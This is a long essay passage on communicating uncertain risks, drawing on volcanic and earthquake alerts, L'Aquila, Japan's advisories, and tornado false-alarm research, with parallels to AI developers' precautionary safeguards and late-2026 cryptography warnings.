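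The rate of uplift has changed several times since. The ground rose by about 15 mm a month in mid-2025 and about 25 mm a month from October. The rate fell to roughly 10 mm a month from February 2026, according to Osservatorio Vesuviano's official weekly bulletin, *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026). A swarm of earthquakes on 31 July reached magnitude 4.7. In the last full week of November the observatory recorded 102 earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 2.4, and on 1 December it reported no sign of a significant change in the short term. According to Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the INGV study* (2026), researchers at INGV and the University of Geneva had concluded earlier in the year that present conditions could not set off an eruption. They thought there might be magma 4 km down, but too little to be likely to reach the surface.

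Yellow has therefore covered very different conditions, and residents have to read the bulletin to learn how this month differs from last month. The colour also refers to the risk of an eruption, while earthquakes may be the more immediate danger. The mayor of Pozzuoli, the town at the centre of the uplift, told Euronews that some 15,000 buildings in the affected area needed checking. For unrest that lasts decades, a separate earthquake rating and a fixed date for reviewing the colour would probably help more than extra colours.

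### Precautionary activation in AI

AI developers have begun to raise their own levels before they are sure a model is dangerous, much as volcano observatories do during unrest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, including stronger protection against theft and filters against requests for help with weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for giving significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

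Winson and colleagues wanted observatories to move early in this way, and the cost-loss rule supports it. Filters annoy some legitimate users and better security costs money, but a biological attack would do much more harm. A developer can also loosen these measures later, but it cannot retrieve a stolen model.

The weakness of "cannot rule out" is that it sets no probability threshold. Hardly anything can be ruled out completely, so developers could apply the phrase to every model or to none, depending on how cautious they are. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4, and the need for ASL-3 for a smaller model released the same day. Outsiders could still check such decisions more easily if the testers gave a probability, even a rough one such as 5% to 20%, and the company had said beforehand that it would act at 5%. This would also separate the roles as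 Papale proposes, with one group estimating the danger and another taking responsibility for the cut-off.

Deciding when to end a precautionary level is harder, because a year without harm may only mean that the safeguards worked. More testing is the better check, and a developer could publish whether later tests confirmed or ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. Otherwise a provisional measure can continue with no clear end, like the yellow alert at Naples. OpenAI applied the same precaution to its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025.

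Unlike a volcano, a model does not become less dangerous on its own. Its weights stay the same after release, while users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better tools, so people tend to be able to do more with it over time. A month without incidents is therefore a poor reason to lower the alert level. Good reasons would be a stronger test showing that the first one had overestimated the model, or better outside defences, such as tighter checks by companies that make DNA to order. A waiting period after either of these would guard against a hasty decision, particularly when a competitor has just released a model.

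### How much evidence a government should need

So far the developer has done the jobs of both the volcanologist, who assesses the danger, and the civil defence chief, who decides how to respond. This lets it act quickly when the response is a safeguard on its own product. It works less well when the right response is to stop a release, because the company loses the revenue while most of the protection goes to other people. In such cases somebody outside the company needs the power to act, and the law has to specify what evidence they need.

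On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft sets a very high threshold for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

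Anthropic had applied its own safeguards in 2025 on much weaker evidence. The two positions may be consistent. Blocking a model costs far more than adding filters to it, so the cost-loss rule requires a higher probability of harm before blocking. A government that can easily block products could also abuse that power, and a court is a sensible protection against that.

The word "imminent" is a problem because it concerns time rather than probability. A danger can be very likely and still months away, and blocking a model would do the most good during those months. Once the harm is imminent, little time is left to act. At Pinatubo, scientists became confident that an eruption was coming soon only on 6 June, six days before the large explosions. If they had then needed to convince a judge before anyone could order an evacuation, the hearing would have used up part of those six days, and the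 defence could have called the overseas expert who had advised in May that the earthquakes were "not very dangerous".

The Philippine authorities acted before they had that kind of proof. In early April, when PHIVOLCS did not yet know whether the explosions were related to magma, it recommended evacuating villages within 10 km of the summit, and about 5,000 people moved into camps. It widened the radius to 20 km on 9 June, 30 km on 14 June and 40 km during the climax of the eruption. Each expansion disrupted more lives, and PHIVOLCS had stronger evidence for it.

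An AI law could work the same way. On modest evidence, a regulator could order a delay of two or three weeks for outside testing. The delay would lapse unless the regulator justified an extension. To impose a longer block, the regulator would have to show a court that catastrophic harm was likely enough to outweigh the drawbacks of the block, even if the harm was not imminent. The regulator would have to name in advance the official who makes each decision, and the developer's testers would have to hand over their estimates without having to prove a catastrophe first.

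## Speaking about a danger that is possible but unlikely: the L'Aquila earthquake

By early 2009, people in L'Aquila, a town in central Italy, had felt small earthquakes for months and wanted to know whether a large one was coming. The best available answer was "probably not, but the danger is higher than usual". But the answer they heard from officials was closer to "no". Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people, and Italian courts spent years deciding whether the reassurance had been a crime.

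### Tremors, a prediction and a reassurance

The tremors began in December 2008. For most of the winter they reached a magnitude of only about 2.5, but many residents were worried enough to sleep outside. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, alarmed them further by predicting that a big earthquake would come soon. He based this on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Seismologists do not consider radon a reliable predictor.

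On 30 March a tremor reached magnitude 4.1. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered the national commission on major risks to meet in L'Aquila the next day, according to Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that the purpose was essentially to debunk Giuliani. The experts agreed that his method did not work. They also put the chance of the tremors leading to a devastating earthquake at 1% to 2%. But they issued no written statement, so the public had to rely on what individuals told the press.

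A few hours before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the department, recorded a television interview that aired afterwards. He said scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The idea is that many small earthquakes use up the energy that a large one would need.

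This is wrong because small tremors release too little energy. Each step of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take about 2,000 tremors like the magnitude 4.1 one of 30 March, or half a million of magnitude 2.5, to release as much energy as the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that followed. Several of the scientists said at the trial that they strongly disagreed with the theory, but none of them had said so in public before the earthquake.

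The earthquake struck at 3:32 am on 6 April, after two smaller shocks had shaken the town in the previous five hours. Some families used to go outside after a tremor and spend the night in the car or the square. Surviving relatives said that some of them stayed in bed that night because of what they had heard from the experts' meeting.

### From seven convictions to one

The trial opened in September 2011. In October 2012 Marco Billi, the only judge, convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for.

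Billi had to find a causal link for each victim separately. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* lists the three things Billi considered: what the victim had done in earlier tremors, whether they knew what the meeting had concluded, and what they did once they knew. He excluded victims who had stayed home for other reasons and those whom caution would not have saved. One elderly woman, for example, always slept near her door during tremors so she could get out quickly, but her roof fell too suddenly for that to help.

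On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 deaths, cleared him of 16 others and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

Families have had less success in the civil courts. In October 2022 a civil judge in L'Aquila cut the compensation for 24 deaths in a collapsed block of flats by 30%, judging that the victims had been imprudent to stay inside after the evening's two shocks. In 2024 the town's appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students who had sued the government over the commission's reassurance. It did not accept that the reassurance had kept the students indoors. These rulings seem inconsistent with De Bernardinis's conviction, since one court punished an official for persuading people to stay inside and another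 reduced compensation because people had stayed inside. Both can be right about their own victims, but a resident could hardly have known in advance which advice the law would expect them to follow.

### A trial for failing to predict, or for false reassurance?

Many scientists saw the 2012 verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The American Geophysical Union warned that such verdicts could discourage scientists from advising governments.

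The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, had rejected that description before the trial began. "I'm not crazy… I know they can't predict earthquakes," he told *Nature*. Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter and led the victims' group, said much the same. "The L Aquila Verdict", an article in *Scientific American* by the risk writer David Ropeik, quotes Vittorini and concludes that the case was about bad communication, because De Bernardinis had spoken carelessly and the scientists had left town without speaking.

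Billi's reasons fit the second view. He accepted that the earthquake was unpredictable, but faulted the commission for assessing the risk poorly and sounding certain that the tremors would end harmlessly. Scotti summarizes his argument as "if earthquakes cannot be predicted, their absence cannot be predicted as well". According to the meeting's minutes, a rise in magnitude was "extremely unlikely" and there was no real reason to worry.

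The scientists had reason to be alarmed, though. The law gave the commission the task of "prediction" and defined it so loosely that a judge could treat a poor risk assessment as a crime. Parliament rewrote the definition in May 2012, during the trial, and Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction. Warner Marzocchi, an Italian seismologist, objected that people can be negligent only if there is a standard of good practice. Almost no country had a protocol for communicating an earthquake forecast.

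The appeal judgment supports a narrow version of the false-reassurance reading, in which a person can be guilty for telling the public that it is safe, while experts who assess the danger and keep quiet are not. The defence had argued that the scientists could not answer for De Bernardinis's words, and the court made the same distinction. He had recorded his interview before the experts met, which helps to explain why. The judgment does not show that the scientists' silence was good practice. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals appropriate and the scientists' analysis technically correct, but she told Physics World that a correct prediction is not a good one if nobody uses it correctly.

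Physics World reports that the experts concluded a swarm of tremors did not increase the risk of a major earthquake. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1% to 2%, which is far above the normal level for L'Aquila. People may also have understood "no increase in risk" as "no risk", even though the national hazard map placed the town in the highest category.

After the convictions, officials became much quicker to warn. In early 2013, people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, left their homes and took shelter in cars and schools after an alert, and nothing happened. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, Franco Gabrielli, who had succeeded Bertolaso, called this alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence".

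### How a risk can rise three-hundredfold and stay low

Earthquakes cluster, so any tremor makes another one nearby more likely for a while. In some situations, forecasts based on recent tremors give a probability 100 to 1,000 times the long-term figure (Jordan, 2010, *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*), but that long-term figure is tiny for any given week.

L'Aquila had suffered disastrous earthquakes in 1461 and 1703. If one comes every 300 years on average, or about every 15,600 weeks, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.0064%. If the commission's 1% to 2% referred to the following week, it was roughly 150 to 300 times the ordinary chance, but there was still at least a 98% chance that no such earthquake would happen.

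The next table shows whether evacuating the whole town for a week would be worth the cost. The assumptions are that 70,000 people leave at a cost of €100 each per day (€49 million in total) and that leaving saves all 309 of the people who died.

| Rise over an ordinary week | Chance of the earthquake that week | Lives saved on average | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0064% | 0.02 | €2.5 billion |
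| 100 times | 0.64% | 2 | €25 million |
| 300 times | 1.9% | 6 | €8 million |
| 1,000 times | 6.4% | 20 | €2.5 million |

Governments commonly pay a few million euros to prevent one death, for example when they improve a dangerous road. By that standard, evacuation makes sense only in the bottom row. It would also have needed luck with the dates. After a five-day evacuation starting on 31 March, residents would have been back home on the night of the earthquake.

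van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short‐term evacuations warranted?*, did this properly for L'Aquila. They combined the changing probability of an earthquake with the likely damage to buildings and the cost of moving people out. The tremors had raised the risk substantially, but the absolute probability was still too low to justify evacuating the town. They suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and the worst ground instead.

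Suppose that a tenth of the people live in the most fragile buildings and would suffer 80% of the deaths. Moving only them would cost a tenth as much and save 80% as many lives, so the cost per life saved in the 300-times row would fall from €8 million to about €1 million.

Families could take a smaller precaution of their own by spending the night in the car after a tremor. They would lose some sleep, but another shock is most likely in the hours after the first. By the cost-loss rule, this can be worth doing at a probability far too low to justify evacuating a town. The commission had good grounds not to recommend evacuation, but that was no reason to tell people there was no danger. The reassurance took away the one protection that was worth the inconvenience at such low odds.

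### What the international commission recommended

After the earthquake, the Italian government had Bertolaso appoint ten seismologists from nine countries to advise on forecasting. They presented their findings on 2 October 2009 and later published the full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011). "Operational" means that an agency keeps the forecast up to date and issues it for people to use.

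They confirmed that nobody had a reliable way to predict the time and place of a large earthquake, and recommended working with probabilities instead. Their main advice to governments was:

- publish short-term probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during a crisis;
- standardise alert procedures, so that officials at every level and the public know what to expect;
- decide beforehand which probability sets off which alert, using an analysis of costs and benefits;
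- count the less tangible benefits of information, such as being mentally prepared;
- use what social scientists have learned about communicating with the public.

Without thresholds, the commission in L'Aquila had to decide what a 1% to 2% chance meant while a frightened town waited. Residents had no regular forecasts to compare the figure with. Giuliani had also made the question whether there would be a big earthquake, yes or no. Officials who wanted to contradict his prediction would tend to deny that one was coming.

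The hardest of these recommendations is to put a value on information. A forecast of 1% that prompts no official action may still lead a parent to move a child's bed away from a heavy wardrobe. That benefit is real, but it will not appear in any ministry's accounts. Setting up a forecasting system still involves difficult choices, according to *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), a review of practice around the world.

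### Japan's two advisories

Japan has since tried telling the public about a danger with a probability of less than 1%. The Nankai Trough is an undersea fault zone along the country's southern coast. The government long estimated a 70% to 80% chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within 30 years, which is about 1 in 1,000 in any one week.

On 8 August 2024 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck off Kyushu, at the western end of the zone. Within three hours the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory under the Nankai scheme. The agency said that the chance of a huge earthquake was several times higher than normal, and that about one in several hundred earthquakes of this size is followed by a much larger one within a week. The second figure came from world records, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, or about 1 in 240, were followed within seven days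 by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area.

The government asked people in 707 municipalities to carry on with daily life for one week while they secured furniture, checked supplies and agreed on a family meeting place. It did not ask anyone to evacuate. The reaction went well beyond this request. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and bullet trains ran more slowly on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka. Shoppers emptied shelves of bottled water. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches for the week at the height of the summer holidays and lost much of its trade, while some other resorts in the zone stayed open. The advisory ended on 15 August with no large earthquake.

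A separate scheme covers the ocean trenches off northern Japan. The agency first used it in the early hours of 9 December 2025, after an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 off Aomori. The stated chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week was about 1 in 100. The advice was similar to that given in 2024. People were to keep working and going to school, but be ready to run at once, with shoes and a bag by the bed. It applied to 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. Some hotels lost bookings, but the disruption seems to have been smaller than in 2024, and much of it came from the first earthquake rather than the advisory. No earthquake of magnitude 8 or more occurred that week.

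So the higher probability appears to have caused less upheaval. Part of the reason is that December is outside the beach season. The 2024 advisory may also have caused more alarm because it was new and concerned an earthquake that Japanese people have dreaded for decades. Either way, the probability did not determine how people reacted. Towns and railways knew it but had no agreed rule for what to do at 0.4%, so each made its own.

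The agency's method still improves on L'Aquila. It sets an end date and gives both the rise in probability and the absolute level, so that "several times higher" doesn't sound like a prediction and "1 in 240" doesn't sound negligible. The trigger is a published magnitude, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether to speak. The Nankai scheme also has a stronger warning for when part of the fault has broken in an earthquake of about magnitude 8. The chance of a second one within a week is then more than ten times higher than in August 2024, and people who could not outrun a tsunami have to leave in advance.

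### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

AI developers and the US government faced a similar problem at the end of 2026. Encryption protects bank logins, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take too long to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics, and organisations are slowly adopting them.

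Two sets of AI findings became public within days of each other, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of problems that underlie the post-quantum standards. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses in some of the older cryptography now in use, but did not publish them.

Outside cryptographers reviewed the attack before it was published. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a good example of how to describe a remote danger. The group explains that, against the current standards, the attack would need vastly more computing than the best attacks already known, which are far out of reach. It warns that the attack will probably improve soon and that nobody knows whether the improvements will make it practical. It advises people to keep moving to the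 new standards and to choose their highest security level where possible.

The unpublished weaknesses were harder to talk about. On 2 December the NSA, the US codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement on them with two other federal cyber offices. On 3 December NIST (2026) issued a statement about the research Anthropic had reported. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December.

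| Who spoke | What about | Reassuring words | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and two other offices | Unpublished weaknesses | No "immediate and widespread threat", on their "current assessment" | A threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but later |
| NIST | Research that Anthropic reported | "remains confident" in the post-quantum standards | The unpublished weaknesses, and how confident |
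| Anthropic and OpenAI | Unpublished weaknesses | No effect on the post-quantum standards; not "an immediate threat to the public" | Which systems are weak, and when they might become unsafe |

In the first row, officials deny only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Their statement would still be true if a hostile government could carry out an attack today, but only at great expense and against a few targets. The two companies dropped "widespread" but spoke of a threat "to the public", which also leaves room for an attack on a few targets.

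The word "immediate" in "no immediate threat" is also misleading for a hospital whose records must stay secret for twenty years. In a separate release that day, the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in order to read it later. A hospital record is therefore in danger from the day somebody copies it, even if nobody can decrypt it until 2035.

In that release, the NSA called the new discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told the owners of classified systems to speed up their transition immediately. This does not contradict the joint statement, since a threat can be significant without being immediate and widespread. But readers received both on the same afternoon and had to reconcile them on their own. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the agency told operators to remove several widely used encryption methods without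 saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". People tend to read a lot into a warning from an agency that seldom gives one, which is a practical reason to issue regular forecasts, as Jordan and colleagues recommended.

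Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's phrase "remains confident" seems to refer only to the published research. NIST urged organisations to change over aggressively but named no older algorithm that might be at risk. A hurried reader who wanted to know whether their bank's current encryption was sound could easily take "remains confident" as a yes, although NIST had not answered that question.

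As in L'Aquila, other people filled the gap, though they were far better qualified than Giuliani. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, said it had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the two main older cryptographic methods were affected. A former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the advisories. Bitcoin, which relies on the older cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official trying to calm everyone: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

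Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether any of this was false reassurance, because the findings are secret. The official wording was much more careful than De Bernardinis's. It also came with a call to act, which he never gave, and anyone who followed it would be safer whether or not the danger was near. The line about hoarding food comes closest to his mistake because, although true, it addresses a fear that few people had and may be all that some people remember.

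The most informative part of the companies' statement was that they were bringing forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. By contrast, a presidential order of June 2026 had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. A company that speeds up its own expensive migration by years evidently doesn't think the danger is decades away. Withholding the mathematical details is reasonable, since attackers could use them to work out where to look. The government could still have given a rough period, such as "we do not expect a practical attack within a year", and a date for the next update.

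### "We found no evidence" and "we can rule it out"

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later the companies confirmed that their models had helped to find weaknesses in some of it. Both statements can be true, because a weakness is not yet a working attack. But most outside experts had not seen the unpublished findings, so the fact that they knew of no evidence showed little about what the models had done.

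People can report "no evidence" after a thorough search, a quick one or none at all. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The test never gives a false positive, and it comes back negative.

| Chance that the test detects the ability if it is there | Chance that the model has it after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 0% (nobody looked) | 20% |
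| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

A developer in any of these rows can truthfully announce that it found no evidence of the ability. That result comes close to ruling out the ability only in the bottom row, and a developer can claim to be in that row only if it has measured how good its test is. One way is to run the same test on a system known to have the ability and see how often the test detects it.

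The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 tries, a tester who makes 30 attempts has a 97% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. AI makes attempts easy to repeat, so a short test can be badly misleading even if it is honest and competent.

A fair statement of the weaker kind, with invented details, might read:

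> We have found no evidence that this model can break the encryption that protects websites. Two cryptographers worked with it for three weeks on four common methods and made no progress. We have not tested other methods, and we do not know how likely this work was to uncover a weakness. Somebody with more time might succeed. We recommend continuing the move to the post-quantum standards, starting with data that must stay secret for years. We will report again on 1 March.

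The stronger kind has to be narrower:

> We tested whether this model can extract the secret key from one security chip. It failed in all 3,000 attempts, each using $100 of computing. A specialist tool succeeds nine times in ten, so we know that the task is possible and that our test can detect a success. With 95% confidence, we rule out a success rate above 1 in 1,000. Somebody who makes ten similar attempts therefore has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. We cannot rule out success for somebody who makes thousands of attempts, retrains the model or gives it better tools. We will repeat the test if any of these becomes cheap.

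Three thousand failures thus rule out only that someone with the same budget and tools would succeed within ten attempts. A company that wants to say more has to test more, but for some questions no amount of testing is enough. To rule out any weakness in an encryption method, somebody would have to prove that no efficient attack exists, and nobody has such a proof for the methods in common use. Statements about encryption will therefore nearly always be of the weaker kind, and their writers should resist a press officer's request to shorten them to "there is no danger".

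## Judging what false alarms cost

Officials who hesitate to warn of an unlikely danger often fear that, if nothing happens, people will ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is real, the cost-loss rule needs an extra term, because *C* covers only the cost of protection this time, not the harm done if people ignore later warnings.

### Do people stop heeding warnings?

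Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where false alarms are more common.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm rates. They analysed casualties from 1986 to 2004 and allowed for other differences, such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap between areas, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the amount of notice did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives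 by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Nobody recorded whether those victims had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied behaviour more directly by telephoning 804 people within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asking what they had done. Each additional 10 percentage points in a county's false alarm rate was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering compared with doing nothing.

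That is a large effect, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from 804 interviews. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm rate, so there were at most 17 rates to compare. The response rate was also only 11%.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed 4,049 usable responses to an online survey in twelve south-eastern states. Neither a county's false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. But the average false alarm rate was about 88%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. With so many counties at or near the maximum, the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

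### Actual rates, perceived rates and real behaviour

The studies' results also differ because some used the actual false alarm rate and others used the rate people believed they had experienced, and the two are almost unrelated. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys guessed 39% on average, less than half the true rate, and people in counties with more false alarms did not guess higher. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the actual rate was above 50% in most of the areas.

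People also disagree about what a false alarm is. A forecaster counts a tornado warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in effect, but a family may count it as false because the tornado missed their street. About 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought a false alarm meant a warning given without good reason, and a few thought it meant a siren test.

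The false alarm rate people perceive therefore partly reflects their opinion of the forecaster. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in a large regional survey that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Their earlier conference version (2013) drew on 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Perceived misses also lowered trust, so a forecaster cannot protect the public's trust just by issuing fewer warnings.

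The direction of cause is uncertain here, because people who already distrust forecasters may remember their mistakes better. Lim and colleagues instead found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly *more* likely to have acted. Perhaps people who shelter every time are more likely to notice false alarms.

People's stated intentions are a weak guide to what they will do, because agreeing with a survey statement is easier than sheltering at three in the morning. In the same surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess those warnings.

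Newer work on other hazards is just as mixed. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, in southern Japan. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but this link was weaker among those who had felt pleased or at ease after a false alarm. The actual false alarm rate again had no clear relation to the perceived rate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* covers 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, during a 2023 storm and reports no significant effect of perceived false alarms on any kind of protective action.

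In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert, which reached more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow the system's guidance. They were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, which they had lived with for a year. The results are encouraging, but they can't show how people would react after repeated false earthquake alerts.

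People might learn from experience how often alarms are false without knowing the actual rate, as drivers learn which traffic light is slow, and change their behaviour accordingly. Or the rate may be correlated with something else about a place that affects behaviour, such as how its forecasters work or how people there live. Surveys can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can, because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms.

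### Experiments with stated probabilities

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to manage a company that salts icy roads. On each of 60 nights, the students decided whether to salt, with advice from a computer. Salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile whenever the probability of freezing was above 20%. They varied the probability at which the computer advised salting, and also showed some students the probability of freezing.

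*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results of what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students after exclusions. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who received advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who received none.

| Computer advised salting at | False alarms | Misses, out of 18 freezes | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
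|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students complied less at the highest false alarm rate than at the two middle rates, which suggests a cry-wolf effect. But compliance was just as low at the lowest rate, perhaps because the computer missed most of the freezes at that rate. Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to students who saw only the advice. Showing students the probability as well closed nearly half the gap between their decisions and the best possible ones. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes the researchers as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. The students stood to win a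 few dollars at most, and the false alarm rates covered a narrow range, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a town would respond to a warning after two unnecessary evacuations.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) tested a wider gap in an online experiment in the United Kingdom. People decided over ten seasons how much to spend on protection from extreme weather. About 57% of the warnings were false in one version, compared with 28% in the accurate one. People who had seen more false alarms spent less when they received a warning. People who had seen more misses spent more, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with that of the stated probability, which people kept following even when the forecasts had often been wrong. A careless forecaster could therefore mislead people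 with stated probabilities for quite a while.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reaches a similar conclusion from another cost-loss game. Recommendations to act were less effective than probabilities because they conveyed false certainty, which made them more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Giving both achieved most of the benefit of each. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because people lose patience fastest with alerts that sound like yes-or-no predictions.

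So the cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest, and the cost-loss rule can include it as a number. Suppose protection costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, which makes the threshold 5%. If each false alarm leads 2% of people to ignore the next real warning, it adds an expected cost of 0.4 (2% of 20), and the threshold rises to about 7%. That is a reason to be somewhat more careful about issuing warnings, but it doesn't come close to justifying silence until disaster is more likely than not.

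### Three false alarms and their bills

The direct costs are easier to see. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. If three-quarters of the warnings were false, the false ones accounted for roughly $2 billion of that. The true cost was lower, since many people presumably carried on with what they were doing.

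Most single false alarms cause little disruption compared with the 1976 evacuation on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean. Even Hawaii's needless tsunami evacuation of 1986 was over within a day. Guadeloupe's volcano, La Soufrière, began a series of steam explosions in July 1976, and scientists argued in public over whether magma was rising. One team mistakenly reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have been a sign of new magma. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 73,000 people to leave, and most stayed away for at least three and a half months. No magma reached the surface and nobody died.

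Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano*, put the cost of the crisis at about 60% of the island's annual output. They still concluded that the evidence available at the time supported the authorities' concern. In 1902 a volcano on nearby Martinique had killed about 28,000 people, so *L* was enormous. But the authorities had no rule for when to send people home. If the cost had risen evenly over fifteen weeks, each week would have used up about 4% of a year's output, and a decision that was sound in August had to be justified again in September and October.

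In May 1982, after strong earthquakes and swelling ground at Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California, the US Geological Survey issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three grades of warning. Nobody evacuated, and the volcano has not erupted. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the notice before local officials had heard about it, just ahead of a holiday weekend. House prices are often said to have fallen by about 40% in the following years. Residents were furious with the scientists, and voters removed county supervisors who had backed a new escape road, now called Mammoth Scenic Loop.

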